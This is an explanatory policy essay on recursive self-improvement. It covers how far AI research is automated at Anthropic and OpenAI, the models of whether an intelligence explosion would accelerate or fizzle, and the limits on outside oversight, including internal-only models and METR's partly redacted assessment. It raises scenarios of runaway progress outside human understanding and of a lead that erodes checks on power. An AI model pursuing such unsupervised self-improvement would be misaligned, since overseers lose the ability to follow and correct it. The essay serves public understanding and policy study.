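# Recursive self-improvement as a policy concern: why AI companies may keep it internal, and the case for earlier government involvement

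## What recursive self-improvement is and why it happens out of public view

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system designs and builds a more capable successor, which then does the same. In full RSI, people take no part in the work. No AI company has got that far. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, treats full RSI as uncertain but says it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

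AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development, and it is broader and more ordinary than recursive self-improvement. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts any use of AI that speeds up the research, from a programmer's coding assistant to a process that AI systems run from end to end. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. That is an estimate of automation and does not mean that recursive self-improvement has been achieved.

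Public usage blurs the distinction between strict RSI and research automation. Fortune (2026) describes RSI as the use of AI models to build the next generation "with little human intervention", which still allows for some. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* expects RSI to arrive through many compounding improvements rather than a single breakthrough, so no particular day would mark its start. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, quoted in Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, says that RSI "in the broadest sense" is already under way, but on the strict definition he is describing research automation. Because the term is used so loosely, people who hear that RSI has begun may wrongly picture machines running the laboratory, and people who hear that it is far off may wrongly assume that nothing unusual is happening there.

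Toner and colleagues give two reasons for governments to care. First, as AI systems do more of the research, people are likely to understand and control less of it, because the work yields fewer results a person can follow and leaves less time to review them. Second, if research speeds up, executives, officials and the public have less time to notice a dangerous capability and respond. Both effects grow as more research is automated, so they can occur before full RSI.

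### From thought experiment to company goal

*Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* traces the idea of recursive self-improvement (RSI) back to Alan Turing in 1951. I. J. Good gave it its classic form in a 1965 paper. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made RSI a central concern of AI alignment research in the 2000s and 2010s. This research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

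For most of that time no machine could do any of the designing. Language models that write software changed this, and AI companies began to talk openly about it. Transformer reported that OpenAI announced in early 2026 that its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex had helped build itself. Google DeepMind had already described a model that made its own training more efficient. The Japanese company Sakana AI opened a laboratory with RSI in its name.

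OpenAI went further and set dates for automating AI research. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that it had met its target of an "automated research intern" by September 2026. This is a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI wants that system to work under human supervision, and says in the same post that rapid RSI is not "necessarily an outcome we should pursue". The official goal is therefore very deep automation, and how far that is from RSI depends on which parts of the work people keep.

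### How a company builds a frontier model

Frontier models, which are among the most capable models of their day, are built in a repeating cycle of six steps. AI is now used more in some of these steps than in others.

The process starts with ideas for improving a model's design, training data or training method. Models now propose such ideas, within problems that people set. In April 2026 Anthropic published a trial in which Claude-powered agents (models that act on their own over many steps) worked on an open question in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000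 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

Automation has gone furthest in coding. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. Engineers direct and review the work, and an automated Claude reviewer also checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws.

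The next step is running experiments, often on small models. With each release, Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Anthropic warns against treating these figures as speedups of real training, since they depend on how inefficient the starting code is, but the comparison between models is fair.

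Large training runs occupy clusters of expensive chips and fail in obscure ways. Monitoring runs and repairing research infrastructure are among the main jobs of OpenAI's agents, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the cluster. In about two hours, Claude found the single debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that the same job would take two to three days of human work. According to OpenAI, people still decide whether to enlarge a run or stop it.

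Evaluation, the testing of what a model can do and how it behaves, also relies heavily on models. Toner and colleagues describe using one language model to grade another's output, which companies now do on a massive scale. People decide which results to believe.

People still do the last step, choosing what to try next. To study it, Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the person had chosen better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. In a footnote, Anthropic reports that on 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. This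 second result is more telling, because a system that ran its own research would have to make the good choices as well as correct the bad ones.

Anthropic and its critics disagree mainly about how much this gap matters. Anthropic argues that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, rather than from flashes of insight, and that Claude already does this kind of work well. On this view, if people concentrate on setting direction, which is a small share of the work, each of them can steer far more research than before, and progress compounds even if no model ever acquires good judgement. Sceptics in *RSI Is the New AGI* point to the distance between agents that answer engineers' requests and agents that manage the whole endeavour. One of them, Matthew Barnett of the company Mechanize, also points to shortages of data and computing power. Amdahl's law,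 a rule from computer science, supports the sceptics, since the parts of a process that nobody has sped up limit the pace of the whole. Anthropic has already run into this limit, as human review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of the code. A large acceleration is still possible, but a count of automated tasks cannot establish one by itself.

### A scale for degrees of automation

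"Automated" can mean many things, so the research organisation Epoch AI has tried to define it more precisely. Its paper *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) follows the method of O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks so that economists can study each task separately. Epoch AI lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and rates each from 0 to 5 (AL0 to AL5, for automation level). The table applies the six levels to one task, monitoring a large training run. The middle column condenses Epoch AI's descriptions, and the examples are illustrative.

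| Level | What AI does | Watching over a training run |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing useful | An engineer reads the charts and restarts the run by hand after a crash |
| AL1 | Occasional help, such as looking things up | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| AL2 | Speeds up parts of the task; a person drives and reviews everything | A model writes a script that flags odd readings; the engineer checks each alert and makes each repair |
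| AL3 | Does large chunks under close direction | The model diagnoses the fault and drafts a repair; the engineer decides whether it fits |
| AL4 | Does most of the task from a general request; a person supervises and approves | The engineer asks the model to keep the run healthy, looks in now and then, and signs off on the repairs |
| AL5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | The model watches, repairs and restarts the run, and nobody needs to look |

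Anthropic's episode with the crashing jobs looks like AL4, though one success does not establish a task's level. Longer work still tends to need a person at some point. eWeek reported that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful OpenAI tasks that would take a human four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

Epoch AI says that its ratings are subjective and its list is a first attempt. The tasks also describe how people do AI research, and AI systems might do it differently. For example, human teams write memos to share findings, but AI systems may not need them, in which case a low score on memo-writing wouldn't slow research. Nobody yet knows which tasks AI must take over before each improvement speeds up the next. Reaching AL5 on one task is a long way from RSI, since a company could have AI handle every training run and still depend entirely on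 people to decide what research to pursue.

### Where outsiders come in

Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work, whether or not it releases that model. Toner and colleagues found that researchers at the leading companies often start working with a new model before the public can. The internal-external gap is the difference in capability between a company's best internal model and the best one the public can use.

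Claude Mythos Preview shows the usual order of events.

| Stage | Date | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Before the March 2026 staff poll | Anthropic |
| Internal use | By March 2026 | Anthropic's staff |
| Outside testing | Before release | METR and Epoch AI |
| Release | 7 April 2026 | Users outside the company |

The evidence for internal use is a March 2026 poll in which Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and people tend to overestimate such gains. The date matters more for the timeline than the size of the gain, because it shows that Anthropic was using the model in its research at least a week before releasing it. *Epoch AI*, a set of third-party notes on the model's documentation, lists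 Epoch AI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as the testers who saw the model early.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released on 5 February. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, Mythos Preview was about 8 points higher, a gain that had previously taken roughly six months. The comparison is rough because it relies on values read off a graph by eye. Still, if the earlier trend is the measure, Anthropic's researchers had a tool for some weeks that was about half a year ahead of anything the company sold.

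A feedback loop can run in that interval because none of its steps requires a release. Once a model works, staff can use it to write the code for its successor, run small experiments, grade the results and produce training material. One company employee at the Georgetown workshop described using internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for future models, far more than he could have built himself. If the successor is better at these jobs, it takes them over and the cycle repeats. The loop does not involve customers, although their money pays for the chips, which gives a company a strong reason to release something eventually. Toner and colleagues therefore take seriously a scenario in which enormous acceleration happens "in secret inside AI companies", with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to operate outside.

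Recursive self-improvement raises three questions: whether progress is speeding up, who can know, and who should act and when. Experts at the workshop disagreed about whether progress is speeding up, and Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the question soon. Those who expect an explosion see each obstacle as temporary, while those who expect a plateau see each newly automated task as one of the easy ones. Theorists have tried to specify the conditions under which a self-improvement loop would explode or fizzle out. The most important is how much further progress each round of improvement produces.

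Outside testers who receive a finished model can measure what it does, but not how much it has sped up the research behind it. That requires access to the company's own data, which outsiders have so far received late and with conditions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, covered the models that Anthropic had sixteen weeks earlier, on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, the level at which it has said it will take further precautions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers.

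The Institute for Security and Technology finds broad agreement that RSI is a serious security risk, but no consensus on which signals should prompt closer monitoring, joint action or a pause. The workshop participants differed widely on how likely an intelligence explosion is, yet they broadly agreed that one is possible and that preparation should begin now. Government rules that take effect when a product goes on sale may come several rounds of self-improvement too late, but earlier rules depend on information that companies can mostly still choose whether to share.

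## The September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion and the models behind it

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent argument that automated research could lead to runaway AI progress. It defines an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Its 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern deep learning. The author list shows that people inside the companies take the idea seriously. It adds less support for the mathematics, because it also includes Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who published much of the underlying model in 2025.

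### From thousands of researchers to millions

Chan and colleagues focus on software, meaning the algorithms, data and methods used to turn chips into a capable model. New chips take years of manufacturing and construction, but a company can use a better training method almost immediately. So they ask how much a company could improve its models with the chips it already has.

Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today. The paper estimates how many copies of a model a company could run once the model can do their job. Language models produce text in tokens, which are fragments of words, and OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a person's working day. Dividing OpenAI's daily capacity by that average gives the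 equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

That estimate assumes that an expert-level model would cost about as much to run as today's models do, which may not be true at first. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, points out that models often do better when they use more computation on a problem. The first system to match experts might need thousands of seconds of processing for each second of expert thought, and ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. But the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task, partly because of cheaper hardware. At those rates, a thousandfold excess cost would disappear in one to three years.

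The AI workforce then builds better models, which enlarge the workforce again. Some improvements let the same chips run more copies, and others make each copy more capable. Earlier technologies had feedback loops too, since engineers used fast computers to design faster ones, but people still did most of the work. Chan and colleagues think AI research could differ because each improvement would speed up a growing share of the process. After full automation, even the present rate of efficiency gains would multiply the AI workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

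To make a large speed-up intuitive, they ask the reader to imagine a tenth as many researchers today, which would surely slow progress. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a company that lost most of its researchers would have idle chips, while one that gained millions would have researchers waiting for chips.

### The arithmetic of a feedback loop

Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the research gets harder. Forethought shows this with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers because the easy ideas have gone, the two researchers need three months to write them, a month longer than the first doubling took. If the doubling after that takes 18, four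 researchers need four and a half months, and progress is slowing down.

Now suppose that the number of papers grows by only half each time, from two to three to four and a half. The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over one month, so progress speeds up. If the number of papers doubled each time, it would exactly cancel the doubling of the workforce, and progress would neither speed up nor slow down. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the forecaster Ajeya Cotra's names for the two outcomes, "foom" for speeding up and "fizzle" for slowing down.

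The returns to research, r, express the same contest as one number. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort (all the work done in the field so far). Each doubling of efficiency therefore requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. If the stock of chips is fixed and research labour is proportional to software efficiency, the workforce also doubles each time efficiency does. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

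The table applies this formula to a first doubling of four months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First three doublings | Software efficiency after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times | 4, 2.8 and 2.0 months | More than 60 times the starting level |
| 1 | The same | 4, 4 and 4 months | 8 times |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 4, 5.4 and 7.2 months | About 5 times |

At r = 2, the doubling times add up to less than 14 months no matter how many doublings there are, so the formula gives infinite progress by then. Nobody expects that, because physical limits would push r below 1 at some point. The question is how much progress happens before they do.

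A fizzle can also be fast. Forethought describes a case where r is 0.7 but the first doubling takes only a month, and software still improves about 30-fold in under a year. Outcomes near the threshold are also hard to tell apart at first. In the table, the gain after a year is fivefold when r is 0.7 and eightfold when r is 1, and noisy measurements could easily hide that difference.

Chan and colleagues use a more general version of the equation, in which r is the gain from adding researchers (λ) divided by how quickly ideas get harder to find (β). Averaging estimates from three fields, they get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which makes each doubling about 76% as long as the last. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, an estimate of today's pace. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times faster, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

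The 17-month estimate could be too short or too long. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers produce about 2.6 times as much, which is hard to reconcile with the September paper's own point that extra researchers duplicate one another's work. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sets out the economic growth model behind the equation, in which λ is at most 1. With λ at 1 and the same r, the wait is about 23 months. But the wait could also be shorter, because the calculation starts at the pace of today's human researchers, while the September paper argues that automation would add millions more. Forethought roughly estimates that this increase alone could cut the doubling time from about six months to one or two.

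The equation counts how many AI researchers a stock of chips can run but leaves out how clever they are, so Ord calls it an "efficiency explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter. But a model of rising intelligence might not predict faster growth, because nobody knows how much extra research a smarter system would produce.

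### How much is known about r

Chan and colleagues take their estimates of r from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), written for Epoch AI by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Ho and Whitfill used the number of papers published in a field to measure research effort, and compared it with the field's gains in software efficiency. They did this for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9.

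Those figures are very uncertain. The 90% interval for language models runs from about 1.07 to 3.2, entirely above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields reach down to 0.73 and 0.38, well below the threshold, where an intelligence explosion would fizzle out.

Ho and Whitfill openly acknowledge the limits of their data. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" in language models, which came from computer vision. For software progress they had only an average growth rate, so they had to assume that the pace was constant. They also made a second estimate using OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. Spending on computing grew at a continuous rate of about 130% a year and staff at about 85%, while the training efficiency of language models improved at about 110%. With two-thirds of the weight on computing, those figures give an r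 just under 1.

Forethought looked at a wider set of fields and found central estimates from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Its best guess for AI software was 1 to 4, after an upward adjustment for improvements not included in efficiency figures, such as better tools around a finished model. Eth and Davidson then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because all the historical data come from a period when researchers' computing power grew every year, which it would not do in a software-only explosion.

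### Experiments need scarce chips

That last adjustment reflects the most serious objection to the argument. AI researchers test ideas by running experiments on chips, and a million new researchers would share the same chips as before. Ho and Whitfill estimate the effect with a standard economic formula in which extra labour always helps, but helps less when computing power stays fixed. The adjustment cuts their estimates of r to a third, which puts all of them below 1. The 17-month calculation leaves it out, so it shows what would happen without a shortage of chips and is not a forecast.

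The shortage could limit progress even more if labour and computing power are poor substitutes for each other. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* sets out a version of this objection in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. This ceiling depends on one parameter, ρ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. With ρ at −0.2 and equal weight on the two inputs, the maximum speed-up is 2^(1/0.2), or 32. A 30-fold speed-up would still be extraordinary, since a doubling that now takes 4.5 months would take less than a week. But progress could not accelerate beyond the ceiling, and ideas would keep getting harder to find.

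One reply is that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Abundant AI labour could also get more out of each run by catching bugs beforehand, choosing experiments more carefully and stopping a run once the answer is clear. Most importantly, researchers might learn what they need from small experiments. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

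The GPT-4 example shows that researchers can predict how a known recipe will behave at a larger scale, but it is harder to find out which new recipe will work best at that scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains with a lot of computing power and fairly small ones with little, so small experiments would have understated its benefits. Similarly, the result of Anthropic's trial of automated safety research did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. It is unknown whether useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they must, the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible, according to Chan and colleagues.

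Ho and Whitfill propose testing this directly, for example by giving groups of researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. A test at the frontier would need as much computing power as a frontier training run, so only a few organisations could do it, and most of them are the companies whose progress is at issue.

### Ideas get harder to find and models take time to train

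Chip-making, farming and drug development have needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress, and AI research is subject to the same trend. Proponents reply that r already includes this trend, since an r above 1 means the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. This reply holds only while r stays above 1, and Forethought accepts that r must eventually fall to zero, when no better software is possible on the same chips.

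Eth and Davidson doubt that this limit lies just above human level. Humans were the first animals intelligent enough to do science, but that doesn't mean they are the most intelligent possible. AI systems also use far more computation to learn than a human brain uses by adulthood, so there should be plenty of room to make their learning more efficient. These are good reasons to think the limit is high, but much weaker evidence of how steeply r falls as AI systems approach it. Past researchers could also pursue the easy ideas that each new generation of hardware made possible, and a fixed stock of chips would provide no new ones of that kind.

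Training time is a different kind of limit. A frontier training run can take three months or more, but in the table's case of r = 2, the second doubling already takes less than that. Ord calls the time for one cycle of self-improvement the "generation time" and proves that growth towards infinity is impossible unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. For example, if every generation takes at least a month, there can be at most twelve in a year.

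Companies could shorten the wait by improving a model after its main training, or by using some of their efficiency gains to train faster. If training became 30 times more efficient, a company could cut each run to a third of its length and still put ten times as much effective computing into it. Ord's result also allows very fast growth, because each generation could bring a larger improvement than the one before. Progress would then come in large steps, and people would have fewer chances to learn from a moderately powerful system before a much stronger one replaced it.

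### Some tasks resist automation

The r model starts at full automation. Until then, Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI makes half of the work ten times faster. The project now takes 55 hours, so it is only 1.8 times faster. Even if that half took no time, the project would be just twice as fast. If AI speeds up 90% of the work tenfold, the project is about 5.3 times faster, and at 99% it is about 9.2 times faster, so most of the benefit comes from speeding up the last few tasks.

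Proponents answer that bottlenecks rarely last, because better models may soon take over whatever is holding up the project. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 economic model by Davidson and three co-authors in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research produces an explosion despite such bottlenecks. They also concede that nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much those tasks would slow the rest. Currently, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

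Estimates of when AI will automate the last research tasks differ by years. Chan and colleagues extrapolate a recent trend and find that by mid-2028 AI could complete research projects lasting several months. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, reports a simple forecast by METR in which AI automates more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. If the last 1% of tasks took 1% of the time and people still did them at their old speed, research could become at most 100 times faster. So a permanent human bottleneck could rule out runaway growth and still leave governments very little time to respond.

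### Checkable tasks may be a special case

AI has improved fastest where a computer can check the answer. In mathematics and programming, a model can make many attempts and learn from the ones that succeed, without people supplying examples. That matters because, if present trends continue, people will not be writing new internet text fast enough after 2028 to sustain even today's pace of improvement. IFP warns that gains on checkable tasks may not transfer to tasks with no clear right answer.

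This could weaken the argument by stopping the loop itself, because choosing a research direction is one of those messy tasks. But much of AI research is checkable. An agent can change a training method, run it and see whether the model learned faster, so this part of the loop supplies its own feedback. A decision about which long project should get a company's chips takes much longer to check, so the objection is stronger there.

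If skill at AI research transfers poorly to other fields, the effects could also stay inside the AI companies for a while. Toner and colleagues link transfer to how much data a system needs to learn a new task and how much a field depends on trial and error in the real world. A model that had mastered AI research might still need months of laboratory results to become useful in biology. Some participants at their workshop thought it obvious that a system that could automate AI research would do well at many other things, while others expected each new field to take substantial effort.

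The resulting delay could give governments time to respond, if they knew about it. It would offer little protection in mostly digital fields such as hacking, where a model can practise on computers just as it does in AI research.

### Why a small lead could grow

If an explosion began, the benefits could go to one company, since a company can use its AI to build better AI without releasing it. GovAI, the research organisation where Chan works, summarised the paper in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which warns that modest leads in AI capability could become decisive.

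The r model shows when that would happen. Suppose two companies have the same chips and the same starting software, but the second automates its research four months after the first. By then the first has doubled its software's efficiency. Eight months later, with r at 2, the leader's software is more than 60 times as efficient as it was at the start and the follower's about six times, so the lead has grown from twofold to more than tenfold. With r at 1, the lead stays twofold. With r at 0.7, it shrinks to about one and a half times, because the leader runs into the harder ideas first. The value of r, which is uncertain, therefore determines both whether progress explodes and whether the leading company pulls away.

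Chan and colleagues worry most that a widening lead could weaken checks on power, which work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre everyone else. A state might turn a small advantage in military research into a decisive one, and fear of this could lead its rivals to act first. IFP describes a commercial version, in which the company with the best internal model gains outsized economic power or an advantage in cyber operations and persuasion. It calls these risks speculative.

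Rivals can catch up by training their own models on the leader's outputs (distillation), hiring its staff, or stealing the model itself. They can also rediscover the leader's methods, especially if it publishes some of them. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by four months, and they think this kind of spread could help preserve checks on power.

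That figure is less reassuring when companies hold models back, because distillation requires access to a model's outputs, and outsiders can't get those from a model that only staff can use. The worked example also has a four-month gap, which in an explosion would be enough to leave the follower far behind. A bottleneck would help rivals more, since they could narrow the gap while the leader waited for chips or for a training run to finish. A lead in software may also take a long time to become a lead in anything physical, because new technologies still need experiments, materials and supply chains.

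### Where experts agree and disagree

Toner and colleagues brought people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society together for a day and a half in July 2025. The participants thought an intelligence explosion was possible and wanted better data on how automation is going.

They disagreed about where this leads, and often talked past one another because they pictured research differently. In one picture, AI raises researchers' productivity by perhaps 20% at first, then tenfold and eventually a thousandfold, as each bottleneck gives way to faster progress. In the other, automation rises the same way, but the extra research yields too little to keep improvements compounding, and capabilities level off early. In the models, r is above 1 in the first picture and below 1 in the second.

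Two other possibilities fall outside that scale because people remain part of the research process. Tasks that are hard to automate might hold research to a manageable pace, as Amdahl's law implies. Or the work might keep expanding, so that each time AI takes over an activity, further progress requires a new human contribution. In that case, progress could be very fast while people are still central to it. A precise estimate of r would not settle which possibility is right, since r matters only once automation is complete.

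New evidence often fits more than one of these pictures. Frontier models at the time of the workshop struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools. Newer, more impressive figures are also ambiguous. The share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August, which could be the start of an intelligence explosion or could mean that Claude quickly took over the easiest quarter of the work.

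Toner and colleagues suggest two observations that would be more informative. One is whether people at AI companies keep taking on new kinds of work as they hand their old work to AI, which would favour the expanding picture. The other is how quickly AI climbs a ladder of research tasks, from engineering to running experiments, then proposing ideas, then setting strategy. When they wrote, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, where the sceptics expect AI to get stuck.

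Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automation are not yet large enough for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. The most direct evidence is the pace of progress, and measurements of it so far conflict. Anthropic's benchmarking shows a steeper trend since its Mythos models, but according to IFP, Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

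## METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic is accelerating

Public benchmarks can only measure models that the public can use, but in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic gave METR internal data on how quickly its own models were improving and why. METR concluded in its assessment, published on 5 November, that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI is probably the main reason. This corresponds to an acceleration factor of about 2, where the factor is the current rate of capability progress divided by the rate in an earlier period.

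Both conclusions are uncertain, and outsiders cannot see much of the evidence for them. They are still the best-informed outside estimates of how automating AI research has affected the pace of progress at a frontier company.

### Eleven weeks of access

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their work was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time, or roughly half a year of one person's time in total. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a longer list of evidence from METR that also includes Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds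 up its work and its forecasts for a future model.

Anthropic could turn down individual requests, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it had expected. METR worked from records and interviews. It did not try the unreleased models or ask to, so it relied on benchmark scores from Anthropic for those models.

METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. METR relies on donations, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

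METR has also disclosed a conflict of interest: some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works out of a research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quoted this disclosure in September and argued that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objected that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it.

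METR's findings weaken part of this criticism. METR went on to publish conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic, and according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected to find much acceleration. But an evaluator that works by invitation still depends on the company to invite it back, even if it is willing to criticise that company.

### How the index works

A single benchmark is a poor guide to several years of progress, because once models answer nearly every question correctly, their scores have no room to rise even if the models keep improving. The Epoch Capabilities Index, designed by Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so harder tests can still measure progress after models have mastered the easier ones. Epoch AI scores Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) at about 154. METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the index.

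Unlike a metre, a point on such an index has no natural size, so whoever builds the index has to assume how far apart easy and hard tasks are. Measurements of acceleration are sensitive to this assumption because they compare earlier progress on the lower part of the scale with later progress on the upper part. If the hard tasks are closer together than the index places them, recent progress looks faster than it was.

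In METR's main analysis, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. At that rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in one year as it previously made in nearly two. The table converts each of METR's figures in the same way.

| Acceleration factor | What it covers | Months of earlier progress in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | Main analysis, Anthropic's models only | 23 |
| 1.5 to 2.8 | 95% interval around the main figure | 18 to 34 |
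| 1.1 to 2.9 | Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 13 to 35 |
| 1.4 | Models from all developers | 17 |
| 1.3 to 3 | Values that would not have surprised METR | 16 to 36 |

The entire 95% interval lies well above 1, but Brinsa points out that it covers only uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't account for the choice of which models to include or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Changing that assumption gives estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

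The figure for all developers is only 1.4, which needs a different explanation. Bot Mutiny gives two possible ones from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later climb look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case its scores could be the better guide to real progress. Brinsa adds that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, and any company that recovers from a slow stretch will appear to accelerate.

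METR drew on both the index and evidence that Anthropic later redacted to reach its overall judgment of "about twice", and not everyone on the team agreed with it. The judgment applies to well-specified tasks, meaning those that a computer or a language model can grade. Nobody knows how far these gains carry over to messier work such as choosing a research direction.

### Models that only staff can use

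The Mythos models improved sharply on their predecessors. Anthropic might have made a one-time jump and then gone back to its old pace, or its pace might have changed. Suppose a company's score used to rise by one point a month. If it jumps six points at once and then carries on as before, it is 12 points higher after six months. The same is true if its pace doubles instead. After a year, however, the score has risen 18 points in the first case and 24 in the second.

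Distinguishing a lasting change from a one-time jump requires models built well after the jump, and by October 2026 some of those existed only inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz argues that the released models alone could support a single jump at Mythos, but that the unreleased ones rule it out. He reports that recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's documentation for a Haiku model, to about 1.9. METR was more cautious. According to Brinsa, it thought the newer models made a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump.

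Because an unreleased model has no launch date, METR used the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. Anthropic's August risk report includes a model that will never be released to the public, which the company calls Model 2, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Someone who tracked only product launches would not know that such a model existed or that it might be helping to build others.

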